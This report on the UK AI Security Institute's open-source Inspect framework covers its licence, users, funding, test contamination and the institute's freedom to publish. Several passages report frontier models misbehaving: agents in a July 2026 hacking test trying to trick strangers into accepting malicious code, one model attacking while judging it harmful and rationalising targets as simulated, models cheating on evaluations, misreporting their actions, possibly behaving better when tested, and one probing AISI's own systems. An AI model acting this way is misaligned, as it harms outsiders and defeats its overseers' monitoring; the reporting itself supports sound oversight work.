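Inspect has an MIT licence, one of the shortest and most permissive in common use. Its main condition is that anyone who passes the software on must include the copyright notice and licence text, and the software comes with no warranty. The licence also fits the government's copyright rules for departments, because it does not transfer ownership and gives everyone the same permission.

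The code is on GitHub, the main website for sharing software, under the account UKGovernmentBEIS, according to Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*. BEIS stands for the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which the government abolished in February 2023, before AISI existed. Users can also install a packaged version from the Python Package Index, the standard repository for Python software.

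Some code that carries Inspect's name is hosted outside the government's account. Meridian Labs' *Transcript Analysis for AI Agents* lists Meridian's own account as the location of Scout's code. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Extensions* lists sandbox plugins from several organisations. AISI hosts the one for Kubernetes, Meridian hosts one for a commercial cloud service, and the Vector Institute hosts one for Podman, an alternative to Docker.

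### The five layers of the Playbook

A researcher with a laptop can run the security quiz using Inspect alone, but an institute with a hundred researchers testing dangerous abilities needs much more infrastructure around it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* that most teams build this infrastructure from scratch and rarely document it. The Playbook divides the infrastructure into five layers, which organisations can adopt separately or together.

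The first layer, Evaluate, covers the tests and includes Inspect. It is meant to make tests repeatable, comparable across companies' models, and suitable for agents. Isolate covers sandboxes, with stronger containment for riskier work. A team running the capture-the-flag challenge would need both layers.

Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call. It lets an organisation track who sent what to which model and how much it cost, ideally without slowing anyone down. Run is the platform where researchers do their daily work. It provides their machines, data and computing power, and lets them turn a project into a working application. Scale covers hosting the largest open-weight models on supercomputers, so researchers can study them without going through a developer.

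AISI wrote the Playbook for anyone from a lone researcher running a first test to an organisation "building their own AISI". It is mainly a guide, with links to open-source code "where it exists". Readers can therefore install some layers but have to build parts of the others from a description.

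## Why give the tools away, and what is held back?

AISI had been giving away its testing software for two years when it published the Playbook in June 2026, and its reasons had changed little. It wants evaluators in different organisations to produce comparable results. It also hopes to save them from having to build their own tools, and to receive improvements from them.

At the launch in May 2024, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, argued that working together on safety tests required "a shared, accessible approach to evaluations". Say reports in *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform* that Hogarth also called the release an "effort to contribute back" to open-source AI projects such as Pythia and OLMo, language models whose developers publish their training data and code.

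JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, had already founded RStudio, a company known for its free software for data scientists. In *Case Study*, an article for the open-technology group OpenUK, Allaire (2024) gave trust as another reason for release. Outsiders can read the code and check AISI's methods, which matters if a government wants companies and other countries to accept its results. He also thought an open tool would make the institute a "thought leader" that influenced other organisations' standards. That influence is attractive because AISI can't give developers orders.

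A new institute saves the most, because it can begin writing tests without first hiring engineers to build a framework. Sharing the code adds fairly little work for Britain's AISI, which needs the software anyway. Most of the extra work is answering outsiders' questions and reviewing their changes.

### Open by default

Government policy also favoured release. *Make new source code open*, part of the standard for teams that build digital public services, requires them to publish all new source code or give "a convincing explanation" for keeping parts of it closed. The public has paid for the code, so other people should be able to reuse it. Publishing also saves departments from building the same thing twice and makes it harder for a supplier to lock them in.

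Inspect isn't a public service like passport renewal, so that standard doesn't obviously cover it. But the 2016 guidance *Making source code open and reusable* states the duty more generally, and the Government Analysis Function's *Open sourcing analytical code* sets the same default for analysts' code. Michelle Donelan's remark that she had "cleared" Inspect suggests that ministers nevertheless treated the release as a decision for them.

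The exceptions are narrow. The Cabinet Office's *How to store source code*, a handbook page from the department that now houses AISI, gives three examples: passwords and keys, fraud-detection algorithms, and anything that reveals details of an unannounced policy. A private test of an AI model is similar to a fraud-detection algorithm because both become less useful once the people they are meant to catch can read them.

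### The MIT and Open Government licences

Civil servants' code is Crown copyright, and its default licence is the Open Government Licence. The National Archives' *Open software licences* allows developers to choose another open-source licence if it has technical benefits that save taxpayers money, for example by encouraging programmers to adopt and improve the software. AISI's reasons for releasing Inspect closely fit that description. The Government Digital Service, which sets digital standards for departments, also uses the MIT licence.

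The National Archives' *Open Government Licence for public sector information* and SPDX's *MIT License* give the full terms, which differ mainly as follows.

| | Open Government Licence | MIT licence |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for | Public sector information, including source code | Software |
| Main condition | Acknowledge the source and, if possible, link to the licence | Include the copyright notice and licence text in copies |
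| Passing on rights | Does not mention sublicensing | Explicitly allows sublicensing and sale |
| Patents | Explicitly excludes them | Does not mention them |
| Official endorsement | Users may not imply it | Does not mention it |

In practice the MIT licence and the OGL are similar. Both let people change the code and make money from it, and neither requires them to publish what they build. The MIT licence's main advantage is probably that programmers and company lawyers all over the world already know it. The OGL's ban on implying endorsement could have been useful to AISI, since a developer might want to advertise that its model had "passed" the British government's tests.

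### Who uses Inspect?

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, was an early adopter of Inspect. It had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework, but decided to retire it and build all new evaluations in Inspect. Its undated *Apollo is adopting Inspect* uses AISI's old name and follows a three-month trial, so the switch came between mid-2024 and February 2025.

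Apollo had found it "quite painful" to convert its tests for partners who used other software. It was also impressed by Allaire's team, which often answered complex questions within minutes or hours and sometimes added a feature by the next morning. But Apollo expected to spend weeks converting old tests and would have less say over the design. It particularly wanted stricter checks on the types of data that pass through the code.

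The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later overstated one of Apollo's reasons. When it announced the Playbook, AISI quoted Apollo as citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves", specifically secure sandboxes and interpretability tools. But Apollo had written that it expected Inspect to add such features in future.

METR, an American non-profit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, also moved away from its own software, Vivaria. On Vivaria's website, METR now recommends Inspect for new projects. It has built Hawk, a platform that runs Inspect evaluations in bulk on cloud computers and stores the results in a database. In June 2026, AISI published a comment from METR engineer Mischa Spiegelmock, who called Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations.

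AISI reports that other government institutions have adopted Inspect and its sandboxing toolkit, but does not name them in the Playbook announcement. The clearest evidence about CAISI comes from *Inspect Evals*, an appeal for donations that Arcadia Impact posted on Manifund in autumn 2025. Arcadia, the non-profit that then ran the Inspect Evals library of ready-made tests, listed CAISI as a user and had received detailed feedback from two CAISI staff members. Michael Schmatz, an AISI researcher, added that CAISI had based its version of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, on the one in Inspect Evals.

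Some AI companies seem to use Inspect too. *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025) mentions Anthropic, DeepMind and "Grok", xAI's model. Husain had recently hosted a lecture by Allaire, so this is second-hand.

| Measure | Date | Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors to Inspect | November 2024 | Over 50 | Allaire, for AISI |
| Contributors to Inspect | June 2026 | More than 240 | UK AI Security Institute |
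| Ready-made evaluations | November 2024 | Dozens | Allaire, for AISI |
| Ready-made evaluations | September 2025 | More than 90 | Arcadia, on Manifund |
| Ready-made evaluations | June 2026 | More than 200 | UK AI Security Institute |

All these figures come from AISI or an organisation it was paying. They show that the project has grown, but a count of contributors usually includes anyone whose change was accepted, however small. At least one outsider contributed a lot. In Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, a contributor describes seven months of work that led to 56 accepted changes, 28 of them in Inspect itself. The changes included the feature for editing scores.

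### Who maintains it?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) credits Inspect jointly to itself and Meridian Labs in the software's documentation. Allaire began the project during a sabbatical at AISI, according to Husain, and later founded Meridian, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools. Inspect's code is still in a government account.

Anthropic has also given Meridian its testing tool, Petri, which AISI uses to study whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic wanted Petri to be independent of any AI company so that people across the industry would trust the tool's results. The independence of the tools also depends on who funds Meridian, which Anthropic did not mention in its announcement.

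Inspect's developers have released about two versions a week. AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) lists more than 200 between April 2024 and May 2026. By late November the version number had reached at least 0.3.285, so AISI's move to the Cabinet Office in July does not seem to have slowed the work much.

Inspect Evals has had more trouble getting funding. AISI had been paying Arcadia to manage it since January 2025, and by September Arcadia had delivered about £110,000 of work. Arcadia then asked for funding for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5, but got enough for 1.2 because of AISI's budget and a new requirement to include VAT.

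Arcadia calculated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to answer most bug reports and proposed changes on schedule, but it expected to have fewer than 45. It asked donors for $50,000 and raised it. One donor was Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo, who thought a large funder should be supporting the project instead.

Allaire had invited the whole field to contribute, but two years later the rules were narrower. According to AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the package's page in November, a London non-profit called Generality Labs now maintains the collection and accepts code only from contributors it has approved in advance. Anyone else can report a fault or list a test that they host themselves.

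If the government stopped paying for Inspect, people could still use it. The MIT licence covers the copies they already have, and anyone could develop the latest version further under another name. But Inspect would lose some of the people who review changes, fix faults and keep it working with more than 20 model providers. Meridian is the obvious successor, and Apollo and METR would have good reasons to help. Arcadia's experience suggests that the first signs of trouble would be slow replies and more unfixed bugs.

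### Why keep some tests private?

AISI can use open software without publishing its test questions. An Inspect task can load its dataset from a file on AISI's own computers, and the MIT licence does not require anyone to share the tests they write.

Keeping test questions private matters because companies train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. Suppose researchers write 100 questions, and a model can answer 60 of them. They publish the questions and answers online, and other people copy some into papers and forum posts. A company collecting text for its next model picks up 20 of the questions, perhaps without noticing.

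The new model has memorised those 20 answers but is otherwise no more capable than the old one. It could have worked out 12 of them anyway, so memorisation adds eight correct answers and raises the score from 60% to 68%.

Researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether an eight-point rise came from leakage, real improvement or luck. Luck is possible because the standard error on 100 questions is about five percentage points. If the researchers knew which questions had leaked, they could see that the model got all 20 of those right but still only 60% of the others (48 of 80). They rarely know this, because copies may be reworded or translated. Writing new questions of the same difficulty is more reliable, and the model should score about 60% on them.

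Researchers sometimes add a unique string of characters to a published test so that companies can find the test and filter it out. This works only if the companies do the filtering and everyone who copies a question also copies the string.

Agents can also benefit from leaks. In the capture-the-flag example from Inspect's documentation, the scorer only checks whether the model's answer contains the secret string. A model that memorised the string from a published solution could submit it without breaking into anything. Changing the string would prevent that, but a model that remembered the method would still have an easier task.

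Leaked questions from tests of dangerous abilities make a model look more capable than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution. Leaks from tests of safeguards are more worrying because they can make a model look safer than it is. A company could train its model to refuse every harmful request on a published list, and the model might still comply when someone rephrased those requests.

Public rankings would make developers more tempted to train their models for the test. Jackson (2024) reports in *U.K.’s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform* that when AISI released Inspect, the chief executive of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, said he was interested in creating a leaderboard of results.

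Jay Bailey, a former AISI engineer who became head of technology and standards for Inspect Evals, has suggested deciding which tests to publish by asking whether their developers would be happy for AI companies to train on them. They might not be if a test measures advanced mathematics, and would have to decide whether learning more about models' abilities was worth letting companies train on it. If a test measures moral reasoning, they might want companies to try to improve their scores.

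AISI uses both public and private tests. It holds back some questions, such as the chemistry and biology questions used for its first published results, though it often has to trust companies not to record them during testing. Public tests still have other uses. Arcadia reported that evaluators ran them to check that their software was set up correctly for a new model, and to investigate odd results during a testing exercise.

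### What are the costs of openness?

The most obvious worry is that a criminal could use Inspect to try thousands of jailbreaks and score the results automatically, though a competent programmer could write a basic version of that in an afternoon. Finding attacks that work and knowing which dangerous questions to ask are harder, and AISI can withhold its attacks and questions while still releasing the framework.

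Models might also learn to recognise Inspect. Anthropic has found that models can often detect a test from its artificial details, and Inspect's standard prompts and tool names are public. A future model that recognised them might behave better than usual. Researchers can change the wording or copy the conditions of real use more closely, as Anthropic has tried to do with an add-on for Petri.

AI has also revived an old objection to open code, that attackers can search it for weaknesses. In early May 2026 NHS England ordered several hundred public code repositories closed, according to *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026). NHS England acted after receiving reports of vulnerabilities through an Anthropic programme that gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Terence Eden, who used to lead the health service's work on open technology, urged people to complain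 to their MPs (Digital Health, *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns*, 2026).

GDS and DSIT responded on 14 May with *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. They accepted that published code could help attackers work faster, and cited AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview as evidence of how quickly AI was improving at hacking. But they argued that the main danger came from weaknesses and slow repairs, which closing the code would not fix. They said departments should keep code open by default. To justify closing it, departments should identify the likely attacker, what publication would add and how it could realistically lead to harm.

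Kimmich and John, who favour open source, welcomed this but pointed out that guidance is easy to ignore without enforcement. AISI released the Playbook five weeks later, so it evidently did not see its own findings about hacking as a reason to stop sharing code. Closing Inspect now would achieve little because so many people already have copies.

A more serious risk is a supply-chain attack, in which someone slips malicious code into Inspect or a package it uses. The May 2026 version of Inspect depends directly on 39 other packages. Anyone who installs a compromised update could expose private test questions or the keys that give access to unreleased models. AI agents may make such attacks more common. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that some agents AISI was testing in summer 2026 tried to insert malicious code into another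 open-source project.

Inspect would still have those 39 dependencies if it were private. The National Cyber Security Centre's advice, as summarised by Kimmich and John, is to keep an inventory of dependencies, scan them and control updates. Users can also stay on a version they have checked, though with two releases a week few will check every one. The new limit on who can contribute to Inspect Evals should make it harder for a stranger to insert code there, whether or not that was its purpose.

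Inspect's success also makes it harder for evaluators to check each other's results. Apollo and METR used to run their tests on software they had written themselves, so if one of them got the same result as AISI, a bug in the framework was an unlikely explanation. Now that all three use Inspect, a bug in it could distort all their results, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

Shared tests carry the same risk. In 2025, users told Arcadia about tests that had failed without warning, for example because a tool was badly configured or nobody had noticed the model cheating. A mistake in the public version of Cybench could have carried over into CAISI's version.

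The usual reply is that a shared tool gets more scrutiny than several private ones, and each repair reaches everyone. This is convincing for crashes and obvious errors, but less so for a subtle fault that produces believable scores, because nobody has a reason to look for it. When a government plans to act on a result, it would be worth having another team repeat some of the tests on separate software. One option is METR's Vivaria, which still works, although METR is winding down work on new features.

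## Can an institute inside a ministry publish unwelcome findings?

AISI has published findings that embarrassed the AI companies it depends on and, in August 2026, findings that embarrassed AISI itself. Cases where it contradicted the policy of the ministers it answers to are much harder to find. There seems to be no public case of anyone in government stopping AISI from publishing a result, although a successful attempt would probably stay secret.

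### The incident of July 2026

AISI's own mistakes helped create the hardest test of its openness so far. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents in one of its hacking tests went beyond their task and tried to trick real people into accepting malicious code. They failed, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. The researchers running the test began checking the agents' activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Later that day AISI cut off all users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. On 4 August, a week after the alert, AISI published a summary and a 35-page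 technical report.

The test compared seven models on two practice networks. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions and named the two models responsible.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five, well above the headline figure of 10 in 122. But the one-in-five rate is a poor guide to how the model would behave elsewhere, because one agent's sustained effort produced most of the actions and the test conditions were unusual.

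Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, where much of the activity took place, about the incident. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI also contacted other affected parties. It was already investigating the incident with Anthropic and OpenAI, so both companies presumably expected the report. AISI has not said which ministers saw the report in advance, or who cleared it.

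AISI was frank about its own part. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to find out what the models could do at their most capable. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as they improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog post written the next day, calls the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given that set-up.

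Other passages in AISI's summary are more defensive. AISI described itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and wrote that it exists to bring such behaviour to light "in a controlled evaluation". This test was not very well controlled, since it reached strangers on the internet. AISI also acknowledged that several attempts came close to succeeding and were stopped by someone's vigilance, with no technical barrier behind it.

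AISI withheld the identities of the people involved. Placeholders replace the names of people and accounts in the passages that Willison reproduces from the technical report. This is easy to justify, since the people the agents targeted had never agreed to take part in a government experiment.

AISI would have struggled to keep the whole incident quiet. Some of the evidence was on a public website, where an outsider had already warned others about the code. GitHub, the National Cyber Security Centre and two AI companies knew about it. Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed incidents involving their own models a few days earlier, so a later leak would have made AISI look worse than the companies it tests. The disclosure is therefore good evidence that AISI can publish quickly and admit mistakes, but weaker evidence that it would publish something damaging that only the government knew.

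The disclosure was still useful to the public. Out-Law reports that some commentators had suspected the companies of staging their incidents to show off how powerful their products were. AISI has no product to sell, so its account is harder to dismiss as marketing.

### What AISI published next

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had made the three changes it promised in August: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests and the environments they run in.

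On 23 October, AISI (2026) examined why the model had acted as it did. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the fuller account. These AISI researchers recreated the situation in simulations with no connection to real people. Mythos 5 often went ahead with an attack even though, when they asked it separately, it answered that the attack would be harmful. It often justified itself by claiming, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. Other models showed the same problems to a lesser degree.

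This was uncomfortable reading for Anthropic. Järviniemi and colleagues also repeated a warning from the company's analysis of one of its own earlier incidents. Anthropic had said that its monitoring would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

AISI and Anthropic investigated together. They agreed that a few researchers from each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. Each then published its own analysis. They disagreed about why newer models had behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). One explanation was better training. The other, which AISI thought might account for part of the improvement, was that the newer models had noticed they were being tested. This is more worrying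 because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test may not behave well in ordinary use. AISI published this explanation even though it had relied on Anthropic's cooperation throughout.

The public still has to take much of this on trust, since outsiders cannot read the transcripts. AISI agreed to share them with METR, the American evaluator, for an independent review, but that review had not yet taken place when Järviniemi and colleagues published their results.

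### All five models cheated

A week before the alert, AISI had published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which also reflected badly on the companies. The paper defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action that is outside the task's scope or against the rules, such as searching the internet for the solution. AISI used a language model to search the records of its hacking tests for cheating, and found that every model it checked had tried to cheat.

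Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates, which come from 475 runs of each model.

| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

If the runs were independent, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is about three standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. The three OpenAI models' rates are too close to rank. All the rates are probably too low, because AISI's monitor missed some cheating. It may have missed more from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, since AISI did not have full access to their written reasoning.

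The models' accounts of their own actions were also unreliable. When AISI asked about those actions, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. Some models considered in their reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

These results were awkward for AISI as well, because a model that cheats successfully seems more capable than it is. AISI said that its staff read transcripts by hand before it publishes any capability result, and that as far as it knew, no successful cheating had affected its published figures. It acknowledged that this checking slows its work and might become less effective as models improve.

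The same report describes an incident that now looks like a warning. AISI had accidentally set up a test that was impossible to solve, and the model kept looking for a way round it until it tried to get into AISI's own systems from a service on the open internet. A security alert went off and the attempt failed. AISI gave no date for the incident, so readers cannot tell how long it waited to disclose it. AISI strengthened its own systems in response, but it published the report before it had dealt with the danger. Four days later, agents in a different test began acting against people outside AISI's systems.

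By the time AISI published these findings, the government had signed agreements with Anthropic (February 2025) and OpenAI (July 2025) to explore using their technology in public services. It evidently did not treat those agreements as a reason to keep the companies' names out of AISI's reports.

### Has AISI contradicted ministers?

None of these findings was a criticism of a minister's decision. AISI has probably come closest to contradicting the government over the press release for AISI's trends report. In that release, in December 2025, the UK government said that no models in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". Seven months later, AISI reported behaviour that was clearly spontaneous and could have done harm. That made the government's reassurance out of date, though it may well have been accurate when it was given. AISI wrote in August that it had never before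 seen such risks appear so clearly in the real world.

The directors' November letter to Burnham was alarming but hardly unwelcome, since Burnham published it and quoted it to support one of his own policies.

A clearer case would be a report that a chatbot ministers planned to offer the public had failed AISI's safety tests, or that AISI could not do its job properly without legal powers. AISI has come fairly close to saying the second. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, said that rapid progress had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk". A reader could easily conclude that voluntary arrangements were no longer enough. But AISI added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", and offered to help the industry develop standards, which the Prime Minister had already promised to work towards.

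Civil servants can normally publish evidence, but they leave it to ministers to say what policy should follow, and if they argue against a policy, they do so in private. It is therefore easier for AISI's researchers to publish a result that weakens the case for what ministers are doing than to say that it does.

UK AISI sometimes studies subjects on which bad news would be politically awkward. In February 2026, it announced a pilot study, alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit, of how much AI models raise workers' productivity. Ministers had a stake in the answer because they have presented AI as a source of economic growth. The clearest sign of political caution is still the result that AISI left out of its summary of the voter study.

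In September 2026, the White House asked the leading AI companies to hold back new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Politico reported the request on the 24th, and AISI regained access after 17 days (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). During those weeks AISI posted about GPT-6 Astra and about its new security measures, but its blog listing has nothing about the loss of access.

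AISI's silence is not surprising, because ministers and diplomats would normally handle a disagreement of that kind. It also doesn't amount to suppressing a research finding. Even so, no rule required AISI to tell the public that the government's main source of information about new models had been in doubt, and the public learned of it from a newspaper.

### Why suppressed work leaves no trace

Outsiders can't tell from the number of studies AISI publishes whether the department is blocking unwelcome findings. Suppose AISI finishes 40 studies in a year, four of them awkward for ministers, and publishes them all. If it instead finished 46, ten of them awkward, and somebody in the department blocked six of those ten, outsiders would still see 40 publications, including four awkward ones.

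Delay is almost as hard to detect. A paper usually gives its publication date but not the date the researchers finished the work or asked for clearance. A six-month gap might mean that a nervous official held back the draft, or that the researchers were running more experiments. Changes of emphasis are even harder to detect unless someone keeps an earlier draft and is willing to share it.

Some studies that might produce unwelcome findings never begin. A researcher who expects a refusal may choose another subject, and a manager may keep putting off a politically sensitive project. This leaves no draft to leak and no order for a journalist to ask about. Both the researcher and the manager may sincerely believe that nobody has interfered with their work.

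Better evidence would have to come from inside, perhaps as an email, a rejected draft, a resignation, or testimony from a researcher who had lost an argument over publication. Irving's unexplained mention of "government friction" is the nearest thing on the public record. Freedom of Information requests could in theory produce documents, but the exemptions would probably cover the most revealing ones.

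Drug trials had a similar problem because companies tended to publish the successful ones. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. Anyone can now compare the register with the published results and ask about the missing trials.

AISI could not openly register a test of an unannounced model, but it could give a confidential list of the tests it starts to a parliamentary committee or an outside auditor, who would publish the list a year or two later with any dangerous details removed. People would still not know why a result was unpublished, but they would know that the test had been started. AISI has not announced any such arrangement.

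### How official statistics get out

Government statisticians have faced this problem for much longer. Ministers care a great deal about the figures for crime, immigration and hospital waiting times, and the people who compile those figures often work in the department whose reputation the figures affect.

The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 set up the UK Statistics Authority, which reports to Parliament instead of to a minister, to write a code of practice and check whether departments follow it. Under the code, a department's most senior statistician, known as its head of profession, decides what to release and when, though ministers may see the figures shortly beforehand.

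| | Official statistics | AISI's test results |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release? | The department's head of profession for statistics | The department, through a process it has not published |
| Do people know the date in advance? | Usually, by several weeks | Rarely |
| Who sees the results early? | A short list of people, normally for no more than 24 hours | The company that made the model, and others in government |
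| Who checks from outside? | The Statistics Authority's regulatory arm | Nobody routinely |
| What is the legal basis? | The 2007 Act | None specific to AISI |

A release date announced in advance matters most for detecting suppression. If the unemployment figures did not appear on the morning the department had promised, economics reporters would ask why. Nobody outside government can ask why an AISI report is missing if they never expected it.

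The Authority can withdraw its accreditation from statistics that fall short of the code, and it can complain in public, but it cannot fine a minister or seize figures and publish them itself. In September 2017 its chair, Sir David Norgrove, accused Boris Johnson, then Foreign Secretary, of "a clear misuse of official statistics" over the claim that Brexit would free up £350 million a week. Johnson rejected the criticism and stayed in office. But Norgrove did not need a minister's permission to make it, as any official at AISI would.

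AISI presents its results as research, which departments in practice distinguish from statistics. But the 2007 Act defines official statistics largely by who produces them, and its list of producers includes government departments, so on a literal reading a table of success rates from AISI could arguably count.

Some parts of the official statistics system would suit AISI better than others. AISI could announce a date for a regular publication such as the trends report, but seldom for a test of a new model. It would also need exceptions for dangerous details and trade secrets, which matter much less in statistics on hospital waiting times. Giving a senior scientist the final say over timing and wording would be easier and would not require AISI to leave the Cabinet Office. Government statisticians already have that authority while working in the same departments as the officials who advise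 ministers.

### Independence and legal powers

The government once planned to make AISI more independent of ministers. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible for it, told a Financial Times conference that a bill the following year would turn AISI into an arm's-length body and make companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding. No such bill became law. In mid-November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI still had no power to compel companies to share their models, and that only legislation could change this. AISI still has no such power in December 2026.

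Kyle's plan combined two reforms that would solve different problems. Legal powers over companies would secure AISI's access to models, so it would no longer have to worry about annoying developers, but they would not stop a minister from withholding a report. Greater independence from ministers would help with that. Without the legal powers, though, it would leave AISI just as dependent on the companies, and perhaps more so, since a developer may find it easier to refuse an outside body than the Prime Minister's own department.

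Supporters of the present arrangement also have good arguments. In 2024 the AI Security Institute argued that state evaluators are uniquely able to test with national security information, which an independent laboratory might struggle to obtain. Being close to the rest of government also helped in the July incident, when AISI could brief the National Cyber Security Centre the same day and then draw on its help for two months. Irving thought AISI did some of its work well because it was inside government.

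These arguments support keeping AISI's researchers near ministers more strongly than they support letting ministers control AISI's publications. AISI would keep its links with the intelligence agencies even if its chief scientist decided when reports came out. But ministers might trust it less. If they expected every awkward result to be published within weeks, they might ask AISI fewer awkward questions, or ask another team.

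Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI has been highly effective and do not call for it to leave government, but they warn that it can no longer count on early access to models. They want it to become useful in ways that depend less on the companies, for example by making Inspect the standard tool for British firms that test AI systems and by helping to set testing requirements for AI used in critical infrastructure. This would give AISI more allies in Britain. It would also give ministers more reasons to care about what it publishes, since its findings could affect which British firms won contracts.

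*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), published a few months before the July incident, is the most systematic assessment of AISI's position. Rost rated six ways of governing AI, from American sentencing software to the companies' own promises, as strong, adequate, strained or failing. AISI received the following ratings.

| Quality | Rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Adequate | It publishes reports and tools, and answers to Parliament |
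| Legitimacy | Strained | Ministers created it without legislation and narrowed its remit |
| Power to correct AI systems | Failing | It cannot demand access or block a release |
| Protection from arbitrary power | Strained | Companies can stop cooperating whenever they like |
| Authority at the right level | Adequate | It works with institutes abroad and shares its tools, though those links are fragile |
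| Resilience | Strained | It has no legal basis, and nothing would replace it |

Rost based the accountability rating on AISI's published evaluations, the trends report, the release of Inspect and scrutiny by the Commons science committee. Rost judged that together these provided more transparency than any voluntary regime. But Britain had no effective system for reporting AI incidents, and nobody had to tell Parliament or the public if a company refused to let AISI test a model.

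The rating of "adequate" seems slightly generous. Rost defines accountability as requiring information, a forum where someone has to explain themselves, and a body that can impose consequences. The evidence covers the first two, but there is little evidence on the third. Most of the information also comes from what AISI chose to publish about its own work, and Rost counts dependence on self-reporting as a sign of strain. Rost rated the cases alone and accepts that another analyst could reasonably disagree in places, especially on the border between adequate and strained.

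A second analyst could cite the July incident in support of either rating. AISI disclosed it within a week, named the models and listed its own errors, which is more than many regulated companies would do. But Rost had found no effective reporting system that could have forced AISI to disclose the incident, and AISI's own staff decided what to disclose about its mistakes.

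## How do the rules differ in other countries?

American government scientists have had firmer formal rights to publish than British ones, but CAISI, the American institute, has published much less than AISI, the British one, since June 2026, when White House officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its reports on AI models. The European Union's AI Office can demand information from companies but must keep much of it secret. The institutes in Singapore and Japan are better known for tools and guides than for assessments of particular models.

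### Publishing as an American government scientist

CAISI's parent agency, NIST, is part of the Commerce Department. NIST's scientists publish often, but each paper needs approval first. Colleagues and managers review the draft, and an editorial review board must then approve it before it goes to a journal or conference. It is unclear whether CAISI's web reports on models go through the same board.

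The Commerce Department's 2008 order on public communications gives special treatment to "fundamental research", meaning work that scientists ordinarily publish. The agency's head or a delegate must approve it, but may not refuse because of the findings' implications for policy, budgets or management. Researchers may also give reporters their scientific conclusions if they make clear when these are not the department's view. The British codes list no grounds for refusal and require a minister's authorisation for talking to journalists.

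The American protection does not cover research containing proprietary or classified information, or anything that also discusses policy. A paper on how to measure jailbreaks would normally be protected. A report on an unreleased model might not be, and one advising Americans against Chinese software almost certainly would not be. Officials therefore have the most discretion over the results of greatest public interest.

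The department's scientific integrity policy used to offer further protection by banning political interference. Wang (2026) reported in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* that the department removed the ban after the Census Bureau, another Commerce agency, issued a report tied to a think tank aligned with President Trump. If the 2008 order still applies unchanged, it should rule out some politically motivated refusals, but a NIST researcher who complained about one would now have less to rely on.

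Copyright also differs between Britain and the United States. The Crown owns the copyright in what British officials write and chooses a licence for it. Section 105 of the US Copyright Act denies copyright to work that federal employees prepare as part of their official duties, so anyone in the United States can copy and change their reports and code without permission. NIST therefore has no American copyright in this work to license, although the US government can claim copyright abroad.

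In January 2025 the American institute released its own version of AgentDojo, an academic test of whether attackers can hijack AI agents. Its employees' changes have no US copyright, but the university researchers who wrote the original keep the copyright in their work. Contractors and company partners can also own what they write. Section 105 covers only what people may do with a work once they have it, and does not require an agency to publish anything.

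### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

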